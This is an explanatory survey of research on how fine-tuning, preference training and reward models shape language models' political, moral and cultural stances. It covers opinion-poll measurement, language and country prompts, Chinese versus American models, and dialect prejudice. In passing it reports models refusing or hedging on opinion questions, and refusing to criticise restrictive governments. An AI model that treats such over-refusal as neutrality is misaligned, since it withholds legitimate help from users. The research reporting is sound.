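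The stances came from the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples took a supportive stance. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and nobody chose them for the views on immigration they contain. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations that the researchers examined more closely, 62% were refusals or something like them, and only 38% gave a balanced discussion. Much of the "neutrality" that the Llama model learned was therefore GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to answer.

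GPT-3.5 had already gone through preference training, so a habit that a new model picks up from its answers during SFT may have first come from annotators' comparisons. The same pool of annotators wrote InstructGPT's SFT examples and made its comparisons, so the complaint about that pool holds whichever stage matters more. For an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, the relevant annotators and policy writers are OpenAI's.

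A similar pattern appears in what models treat as a typical culture. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models 1,320 cultural questions that didn't specify a location. For example, they asked what values shape family life and told the model to pick the place. They measured how evenly the answers were spread across countries, on a scale where 1 means a model names every country equally often.

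They could separate the stages for OLMo, a family of models whose developer releases its SFT checkpoints. Here are the scores:

| Model | Base | After SFT | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

After SFT, the models named more countries in total but returned much more often to the United States and Japan. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues say that later training only marginally reduced this concentration. That is true of two of the models, but OLMo 2 32B recovered half of what it had lost, and OLMo 3 7B became slightly more concentrated. The whole comparison was in English, and the base models got a sentence to complete instead of a question, so some of the drop at SFT could come from the change of prompt. The small change after SFT is the firmer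 result because that comparison doesn't involve a base model.

A deeper problem with measuring a base model's values is that its answers to the care-home question average over many imagined authors, whereas SFT trains it to answer as one assistant. Almost any SFT dataset would make the answers less varied, and a study that compares the checkpoints before and after SFT will count this as a change in values.

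### Why ordinary comparisons change stances less

Bhatia and colleagues next ran preference training on their SFT models, using two common datasets. HH-RLHF contains comparisons that Anthropic collected from its annotators, and UltraFeedback contains ratings by GPT-4. They tried three methods: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't explicitly limit drift. They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift".

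The paper's own figures show that "minimal to no" is too strong a description. With UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, and support for immigration rose by 0.18 under SimPO. Those changes are about as large as the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the paper cites as evidence for the power of SFT on Alpaca. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13. It would be fair to say that the changes were smaller than those from SFT on WildChat.

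The researchers attribute the small changes to what they call a low value gap. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers mostly take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Suppose both answers to the care-home question leave the choice to the family, but one is better organized. Annotators in Lagos and Los Angeles would probably both choose the better-organized answer, and the comparison would teach the model about organization. Pairs like A and B, which take opposite sides, are rare in ordinary datasets.

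If this is right, recruiting different annotators would change a model's stances little unless the developer also changed the answers they see. Moral questions were rare among the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, which also suggests that different annotators would have little effect.

Preference data can be made without human or even AI judgment. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preferences, notes that half of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 pair an answer from a strong model with one from a much smaller model, with no judge. The paper also reports an exception to the general pattern. The models' tendency to pick a favored brand from a list did not rise during SFT but did during DPO, from about 46% to 61% in the largest OLMo model by one measure. Preference training can therefore strengthen a preference that nobody meant to teach.

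### Comparisons that differ in values

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. The supporting answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset and always rejected in the other. The table shows the results for the Llama model trained with SFT on WildChat, next to the earlier UltraFeedback results, which appear to come from the same model.

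| Topic and method | UltraFeedback: change in support | Pairs favoring support: change in support | Pairs favoring opposition: change in opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion, PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
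| Climate action, PPO | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate action, DPO | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate action, SimPO | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

With DPO, the wide gap greatly changed the model's stance on abortion, which became firmly supportive or firmly opposed depending only on which answers the dataset marked as preferred. The paper says that DPO moves a model only partway when the data conflicts with its earlier stance, but a rise of 0.90 covers nearly the whole scale.

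The other two methods fit the explanation less well. PPO moved support for climate action more with the ordinary data, UltraFeedback, than with pairs designed to move it, and SimPO moved it about equally with either. This is possibly because UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so training on it took more steps. The researchers also set the learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, following common practice for each method. SFT had a higher rate still. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model, so this setting may explain part of the contrast between methods.

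How much PPO changed a model's stances also depended on the starting point. In models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca, PPO with the opposing pairs raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54, so PPO can change stances considerably in at least some models. One set of results is probably a copying error, because the appendix lists identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models.

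Real datasets do contain some pairs with a wide value gap, and training on only those pairs shifts a model's values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and searched six public preference datasets for pairs where one answer clearly expressed a given value better. They found 4,000 such pairs for each of 49 values, and DPO on each value's pairs consistently moved models toward that value. They had to drop the other 17 values because the public data contained too few examples. A model could hardly learn those 17 from public comparisons, whoever made them.

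*CARE* (2025) reports that a modest amount of preference data collected from native speakers improved models' awareness of Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture more than larger general-purpose datasets did. This is the best evidence here for the critics' remedy, but the project's questions were about culture, a subject on which native speakers had reason to disagree with outsiders.

### A balanced pool and an unbalanced starting model

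Even if a developer collects comparisons with a wide value gap from a perfectly balanced pool of annotators, preference training may not remove a leaning the SFT model already has. Suppose the SFT model gives answer A to the care-home question 90% of the time, and annotators split evenly between A and B. The reward model learns equal scores for the two answers. By the formula for the optimal model, equal scores leave the starting probabilities unchanged, so the finished model still gives A 90% of the time.

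An experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, supports this. They used 200 US survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They trained eleven copies of a Llama model by SFT on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, which produced models whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Then they trained each copy again on every mixture.

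A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven models back to the middle, because SFT trains a model to imitate its data. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started, and bringing a strongly partisan model back to the middle with DPO required data with a clear majority for the other party. With some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, no mixture brought the most partisan models back to the middle.

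The study also found that SFT exaggerates majorities. On questions that the training data covered, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers and 30% Republican ones sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time, and so did models from every other sequence of training stages. The effect mostly went away when the models reasoned before answering. So the loss of minority views isn't confined to reward models and drift penalties, and a developer who used only SFT to set a model's values would still face it.

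### What reward models inherit from their base models

Annotators also have less control over the reward model than the usual description suggests, because a reward model starts out as a language model and can keep associations from pretraining. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score, then trains the result on comparisons.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had noticed that a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama by the same developer and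 trained on the same comparisons scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

The new study repeated the test with 54 versions of the question and two lists of words from psychology, one for agency (individual goals and success) and one for communion (relationships with other people). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did, with a medium effect size. Both groups favored communion words in their ten highest-scoring answers, but the Llama group did so less strongly. It averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words.

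The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already assigned probabilities to these words in the same pattern, before any instruction tuning. The researchers also ran the reward formula in reverse to find what reward would turn one company's tuned model into the other's. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model favored "Freedom" over "Love".

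They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed over about the first third of training but never closed. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the models close together. For comparison, OpenAI's summarization project released about 65,000.

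Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between either model and a third one built on Qwen. Another team's two reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

The same annotators can therefore produce reward models with different values, depending on a choice that developers usually make based on performance. It is less certain how much this matters to users, because Christian and colleagues measured one-word answers to an odd question and did not train chatbots on their reward models to see whether the chatbots would also differ in their values.

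Evidence from the chatbot Starling suggests that a model might not adopt the values of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score the same reply with 181 different countries filled in. On average, it ranked 99.4% of the other countries below the United States, with Morocco apparently the only exception. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of foreign countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). But after training with this reward model, Starling still ranked countries much as its base model, Mistral, had.

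The researchers explain this result by arguing that a reward model affects only the kinds of answers that the language model writes during training. If none of the training prompts call for opinions about countries, the way the reward model scores such opinions has no effect. An audit that finds bias in a reward model therefore identifies a risk, but only testing the chatbot can show whether it is biased too. The result also means that the finished model keeps its base model's preferences on topics the training prompts don't cover.

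Other work also points to pretraining. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models weigh competing values during preference training. It found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had a more lasting effect on these trade-offs than the choice of feedback dataset or training method. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven base models already distinguished five kinds of moral concern in their internal activity, and that later training rearranged these distinctions but didn't create them. But a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without favoring either, so later training could still have a large effect on which values it favors.

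### Whether developers' own models follow the pattern

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, and the training experiments mostly used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Much of the data came from other models. A large company may collect millions of new human comparisons, repeat the stages several times, or write pairs to contrast one value with another, as constitutional AI does for harmlessness. Any of these could give preference training more influence than it had in these experiments. In the checkpoint comparisons, developers also changed many things between stages, so Ryan and colleagues could not test which change caused which effect.

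In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. Each model's two versions behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals, harmful answers and cheating on programming tasks. The result surprised the team, which warned against assuming the same of other companies' models or future Gemini models. The tests also measured safety behavior, not opinions on immigration or family duty. Still, the results make it harder to dismiss the open-model findings as peculiar to small models and inexpensive data.

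Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that when a trait appears during SFT, removing the examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly. The paper calls some of these traits "hereditary", including expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date. A developer who wanted a less American or less evasive assistant might have the same difficulty, and would probably need to add examples of the answers they wanted as well as delete the ones they didn't.

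## Whose opinions and cultural values trained models express

Users interact only with the finished model, whichever stage of training gives it its values. Researchers usually study those values by giving the model an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's answers to the same survey. Models from Western companies have mostly answered most like liberal, educated people in rich Western countries. The scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions, but the general pattern has held up fairly well.

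### Giving a model an opinion poll

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to trust in science. Pew also records demographic information about its respondents, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Catholics or widowed people, had answered.

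People in a group give a spread of answers to a question, so the researchers needed a comparable spread from a model. They showed the model a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter as the next piece of text. They excluded refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

Suppose a poll asks whether adult children have a duty to care for ageing parents at home. In an invented public, 30% strongly agree, 30% agree, 25% disagree and 15% strongly disagree. A model puts all of its probability on "disagree". To turn the public's answers into the model's, 30% of people would have to move two steps along the scale and 45% would have to move one step, an average of 1.05 steps per person. This average is the Wasserstein distance, W. With N possible answers nobody can be more than N − 1 steps away, so the score for a question is

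1 − W / (N − 1)

In the example this is 1 − 1.05/3, or 0.65. A perfect match scores 1. A model's score for a group is the average over all the questions.

The score favors models that spread probability across the answers. A model that gave each of the four answers a 25% chance would be only 0.25 steps from the public and would score 0.92, although it favors no answer. A model that always chose "agree" would score 0.72, although most of the public agrees at least somewhat. A tuned model that nearly always gives the same answer can therefore score worse than a base model that is close to guessing.

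### What the American polls showed

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. Every model was further from the opinions of the US public than any of the 60 demographic groups were. Most were about as far from public opinion as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The table compares an early OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF.

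| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched every group in the table worse than the base model did, but its match with conservatives and poorer people fell more than its match with liberals and richer people. People often summarize this result as a shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, which is true only of how the groups rank. The income gap is also small, at 0.016 after tuning. Tuning wasn't the only change, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a newer base model. AI21's tuned model stayed close to that company's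 base models, so tuning doesn't always reorder the groups.

Much of the overall drop probably comes from text-davinci-003 putting more than 99% of its probability on one answer to most questions. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with over 99% probability, but no large group of real Democrats is that unanimous. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers toward its most common one, the model looked much more like liberals and moderates. The model's near-certainty looks like the preference collapse that a weak drift penalty can cause.

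OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups that resemble the young, educated annotators in the InstructGPT survey. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but don't conclude that the annotators caused the match, because OpenAI has not published who worked on its commercial models. The worst-matched groups included people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. Some of these groups overlap, since many widowed people are old. Nobody in the InstructGPT survey was 65 or older, but missing annotators can't be the whole explanation, because all nine models matched these groups poorly, including base models that no annotator had touched.

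The models also did not consistently take one side. Two of the tuned models that were liberal overall came closest to conservatives on religion, so a score averaged over many topics is a poor guide to how a model will answer on any one of them.

### Comparisons across countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of beliefs around the world. They gave the questions to one of Anthropic's models, trained with RLHF and constitutional AI.

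The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, even though its constitution included principles encouraging non-American perspectives. The annotators were mostly North American, but the team was surprised to find that varying the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This fits the evidence that preference training changes a model's stances less than earlier training stages do.

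A model's answers can be most similar to one country's and still differ greatly from them. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model is closest to the Americans here but barely reflects how divided they are.

Other comparisons with the World Values Survey point in the same direction. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with people from many societies. Psychologists coined the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the unusual populations that most of their experiments had relied on. On tests of thinking style, the models resembled people less the further those people's society was from WEIRD ones (correlation −0.70).

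*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on a map of cultural values covering 107 countries and territories. The map has two dimensions, calculated from ten survey questions. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned toward self-expression, while their positions on the traditional–secular dimension varied with no trend over time.

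The paper doesn't list the United States among the three closest countries for any of the GPT models, so "American values" describes what these models express only loosely. On matters like tolerance and authority, they are closer to northern Europe than to the United States, and closer to liberal Americans than to the American public as a whole.

### Asking in another language, or as someone from another country

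Asking a model questions in another language does not necessarily bring its answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers stayed closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. In one case the model, asked in Turkish, defended the right to call publicly for violent protest, although 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent such calls. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it gave the Turkish majority's view.

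Prompting a model in another language can change its answers without making them more representative of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with surveys of the matching populations. The judgments varied by language, but they did not reproduce the moral differences between countries, and they still matched WEIRD countries best.

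Naming a country in the prompt has a larger effect, which is sometimes too large. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians say it is unacceptable, roughly the same share as Americans. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to respond as a Russian, citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Naming Russia therefore took the model from almost never expressing the view of a large minority of Russians to presenting it as the national view.

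Tao and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o it was an average person from a given country cut its average distance from that country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for 29% of countries, the prompt left the distance unchanged or increased it. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94.

Models can also portray countries as too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries close together, near the middle of almost every cultural dimension tested. A country whose real values are near the global average will therefore look well represented by accident.

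### What reward models favor

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) gave surveys to seven open reward models. Each model scored every answer option, and Yang converted the scores into percentages, much as the Bradley–Terry model does for pairs. Scoring the options avoids refusals and rambling replies.

How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model, with scores on the PRISM conversations ranging from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of demographic groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across the seven models. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders, and it was 0.91 for income groups. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education, and those earning under $30,000 also ranked well. Describing a group in the prompt hardly helped the models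 match it, and they usually did better without the description.

This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in OpenAI's tuned models and looks more like the one in base models. Reward models may have inherited it from their base models. The pattern could also arise because some reward models give several options similar scores. Their percentages then come out nearly even, which best matches the groups that are most divided among themselves. Yang's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

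The case of Starling, whose reward model was one of the seven, showed that a chatbot doesn't necessarily pick up its reward model's leaning. Yang also found stereotyping in some of these reward models.

### When the format decides the answer

Very few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters, using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements and no neutral option, and it places people on an economic left–right scale and a social libertarian–authoritarian scale. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which had prompted the models to pick an option.

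Without such a prompt, the ten models tested often didn't pick an answer. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95% stressed that the model could not hold opinions, 63% argued both sides and only 6% refused outright. Some models became more compliant when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

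OpinionQA's method hides this problem. If a model has a 95% chance of opening with "As an AI" and a 5% chance of naming an option, rescaling discards the 95%, and the remaining 5% is treated as the model's opinion.

Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement also shifted its position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for short opinion pieces that took a clear side. On about a third of the statements, each model switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in free text. No statement switched in the other direction, which suggests that the multiple-choice format makes models more likely to agree. About two-thirds of the switches on economic statements were toward the right, and most of those on social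 statements were toward the libertarian side.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, ran similar checks on cultural values with five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the question's format for a cultural difference.

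Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality, ranking Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese above American. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when GPT-4o had to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison among 11 countries. This removes the evidence that the model would rank lives this way without being forced to. The forced choices still matter, because somebody may deploy a model in a setting where it has to rank people.

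Khan and colleagues also tested country prompts and got a more pessimistic result than Tao and colleagues did. Even with prompts optimized on half of the data, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from each other. With a simpler prompt, the ratio was 6.14. Both results can be right, because the studies measured closeness differently. Tao and colleagues compared average positions on a two-dimensional map, where errors on separate questions can cancel out, so a model may land close to Jordan and still get many Jordanian opinions wrong. Khan and colleagues compared 180 answers one by one.

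### Which findings survive

The models' resemblance to Western populations is the most robust finding. It appears across different surveys, several companies' models and many prompt wordings. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and saw no systematic effect of any of them, and a gap as large as the one between Finland and Jordan is hard to attribute to phrasing. Santurkar and colleagues' results also held when they repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the answer options shuffled.

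The models' political leaning is also fairly consistent in direction, though not in strength. In the paraphrase test by Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map however the researchers worded the question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way across a range of political tests. However, the free-text answers moved to the right, which weakens the finding that the models lean left on economics.

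Precise claims are much less reliable. A model's nearest country, its exact coordinates, or a ranking of whose lives it values can all depend on choices that a paper barely mentions. Prompting a model to represent a country's views doesn't reliably work either. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing a model the way people will actually use it and limiting conclusions to that use.

### What models express in real conversations

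In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had a model read hundreds of thousands of anonymized conversations with Claude and list the values expressed in Claude's replies. They found 3,307 values, many of them practical or related to knowledge, such as transparency.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* condensed the list to 339 broader values and looked for them in 309,815 conversations where users had asked for something subjective. The sample covered three Claude models and 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination. The researchers then searched for values that tend to occur together and found four main axes:

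- deference to the user versus caution about risks
- warmth versus rigor
- depth versus brevity
- candor about uncertainty versus getting the task done

Anthropic adjusted the comparison between languages for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so the differences do not simply reflect what people ask about. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

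The models also differed, with Opus 4.7 leaning toward caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 toward deference by 0.14. These shifts are small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four axes together account for only 15% of that variation. Claude also did the labeling, so anything it tends to miss in its own replies, or in a particular language, would affect the results.

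This study avoids the artificial format of surveys but, unlike them, doesn't compare the model with people. It can show that Arabic speakers get more deferential replies from Claude, but not whether they are more deferential themselves or want a more deferential assistant. Its axes also describe how Claude replies more than which opinions it expresses. Someone who asks about a care home in Hindi may get a kinder reply than someone who asks in English, even if both replies favor answer B.

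Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, also compared models with people, but without multiple-choice questions. They collected morals that people had written for stories across 14 language-culture pairs, and asked models to write morals too. Those from GPT-4o and Gemini were close in meaning to the human ones, and human evaluators preferred the models' versions. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than the human ones did, and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values.

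So the narrowness that Santurkar and colleagues saw in one model's answer probabilities also appears in free text. But the evaluators preferred the models' morals, which is awkward for critics who want more variety. Each reader may be happier with a broadly acceptable moral, and a developer who trains on such judgments will get more morals of that kind, even though readers as a whole will see a narrower range than people would have written.

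### Chinese and American models on politics

Most of this evidence concerns American models, but Chinese models are now widely used, and Chinese law regulates what they may say. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to 25 models for the testing company Vals AI and let them answer freely. He scored each response from −1 to +1 by how far it agreed with official Chinese positions or favored the Chinese government.

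The Chinese models generally leaned more toward Beijing, DeepSeek R1 most of all, but several criticized the government plainly. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed documented abuses. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, so their lean showed mainly in how often they endorsed the official position. American models sometimes repeated official narratives too.

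Most models, including the American ones, gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally reduced the pro-China lean. Forcing yes-or-no answers changed the results, sometimes substantially, and led models to reason more about what the tester expected. The old objection to multiple-choice surveys therefore still applies to models from late 2026.

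Ozerov's score defines "favorable" from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so a true statement that agrees with Beijing could count as a lean. The score works better for comparing the same model across languages than for deciding which model is unbiased.

State media may explain part of the language effect. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. If so, prompting a model in Chinese moves its answers toward the text that exists in Chinese, which is not the same as the opinions of Chinese speakers. The difference could be large where a government controls much of what is published. Because this influence comes from the training data, critics who ask only about annotators will miss it.

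Government rules can also affect answers they were not written for. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found that some Chinese models, when asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country, recited China's positions instead, sometimes without mentioning the other country. American models' refusals, whatever the reason for them, also protect the governments that already face the least criticism. Fortune reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they refused requests to criticize a government more than twice as often when the country restricted political speech.

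### What a model should match

These studies measure a model's distance from a population, but Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating zero distance as the goal. They call their dataset a probe, not a benchmark to optimize. A model that matched a population perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices in proportion. For example, GlobalOpinionQA includes a question on whether men make better business executives than women. If 35% of a country agrees, a perfectly matched model would agree about 35% of the time, and an employer who consulted it about a promotion might be told that men make better executives.

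A researcher who wants to predict how a country would respond to a poll needs a model that gives sexist answers as often as people there do, but someone asking for advice does not. Many papers in this area use "alignment" to mean both simulating people and serving them, so when a model fails to simulate Jordanians, it sounds as if the model fails to serve them.

Choosing which population a model should represent is no easier. Weighting everyone in the world equally would move most models away from Finland's values, but it would give majorities in the largest countries a great deal of influence over everyone else. Matching the model to each user's country would treat a dissenter in Jordan as an average Jordanian. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with national averages and make no claim about the ideal level of representation.

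One alternative is to set limits first and look for cultural variety within them. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) measures how closely models' answers to the World Values Survey match those of WEIRD countries, and separately checks whether the answers conflict with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. Separating the two is useful because a model could become less Western by becoming more varied or by becoming more sexist, and a single distance score wouldn't show which had happened. The limits also reflect somebody's values, but governments from many regions have agreed to them, unlike a company's private guidelines.

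Human rights would rule out few answers to the care-home question, because A and B are both respectable views. A model could describe both and ask about the family's circumstances. Many of the "invalid" answers to the Political Compass Test similarly argued both sides. This approach suits questions on which reasonable people differ, but someone still has to decide which questions those are. It works poorly for the question about executives, because presenting sexism as a reasonable position is hardly neutral.

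Differences in manner between languages raise a similar problem. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the variation in its study is desirable, and says that deciding would mean weighing the perspectives of the people who speak each language. A warmer tone in Hindi may simply be polite. But if that warmth keeps the model from telling a Hindi speaker about a flaw in their business plan, they get worse advice than a Russian speaker who is told, and a survey of which tone Hindi speakers prefer would not detect this.

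## Stereotypes, dialect prejudice and cultural erasure

Fairness and sociotechnical researchers who study representational harm look at who appears in the stories and pictures a model produces, and at how it treats people whose background it has to infer. Opinion surveys don't measure either, because they only record the views a model states when asked. In the researchers' best-known finding, models that praised Black Americans when asked about them directly still judged speakers of African American English (AAE) to be lazier and less employable than people who wrote the same thing in standard English.

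### What counts as representational harm

The term "representational harm" comes from a 2017 taxonomy by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. An automated system does allocational harm when it unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. It does representational harm when it portrays a social group less favorably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognize that it exists.

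Suppose a chatbot writes stories set in a care home. If every cleaner is an immigrant and every manager is a White man, the chatbot is stereotyping. If it calls residents with dementia a burden on everyone else, it is demeaning them. If no resident ever has a same-sex partner, it is erasing gay couples, which a reader could notice only by looking across many stories.

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues used the taxonomy to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology. They complained that most never explained which behaviors were harmful, to whom, or why. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others measured stereotypes and imagined a later effect, usually on résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues wanted researchers to treat representational harm as bad in itself,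 because beliefs about how a group speaks or behaves help keep that group at the bottom of a social hierarchy.

### One message in two dialects

Since the 1960s, linguists have run "matched guise" experiments, in which people hear a similar message in two dialects or languages and judge the speaker's character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation starts "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model would continue with adjectives such as "intelligent"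 and "lazy".

For an adjective x, the basic measure is the average over all the pairs of

ln [P(x | AAE version) / P(x | standard version)]

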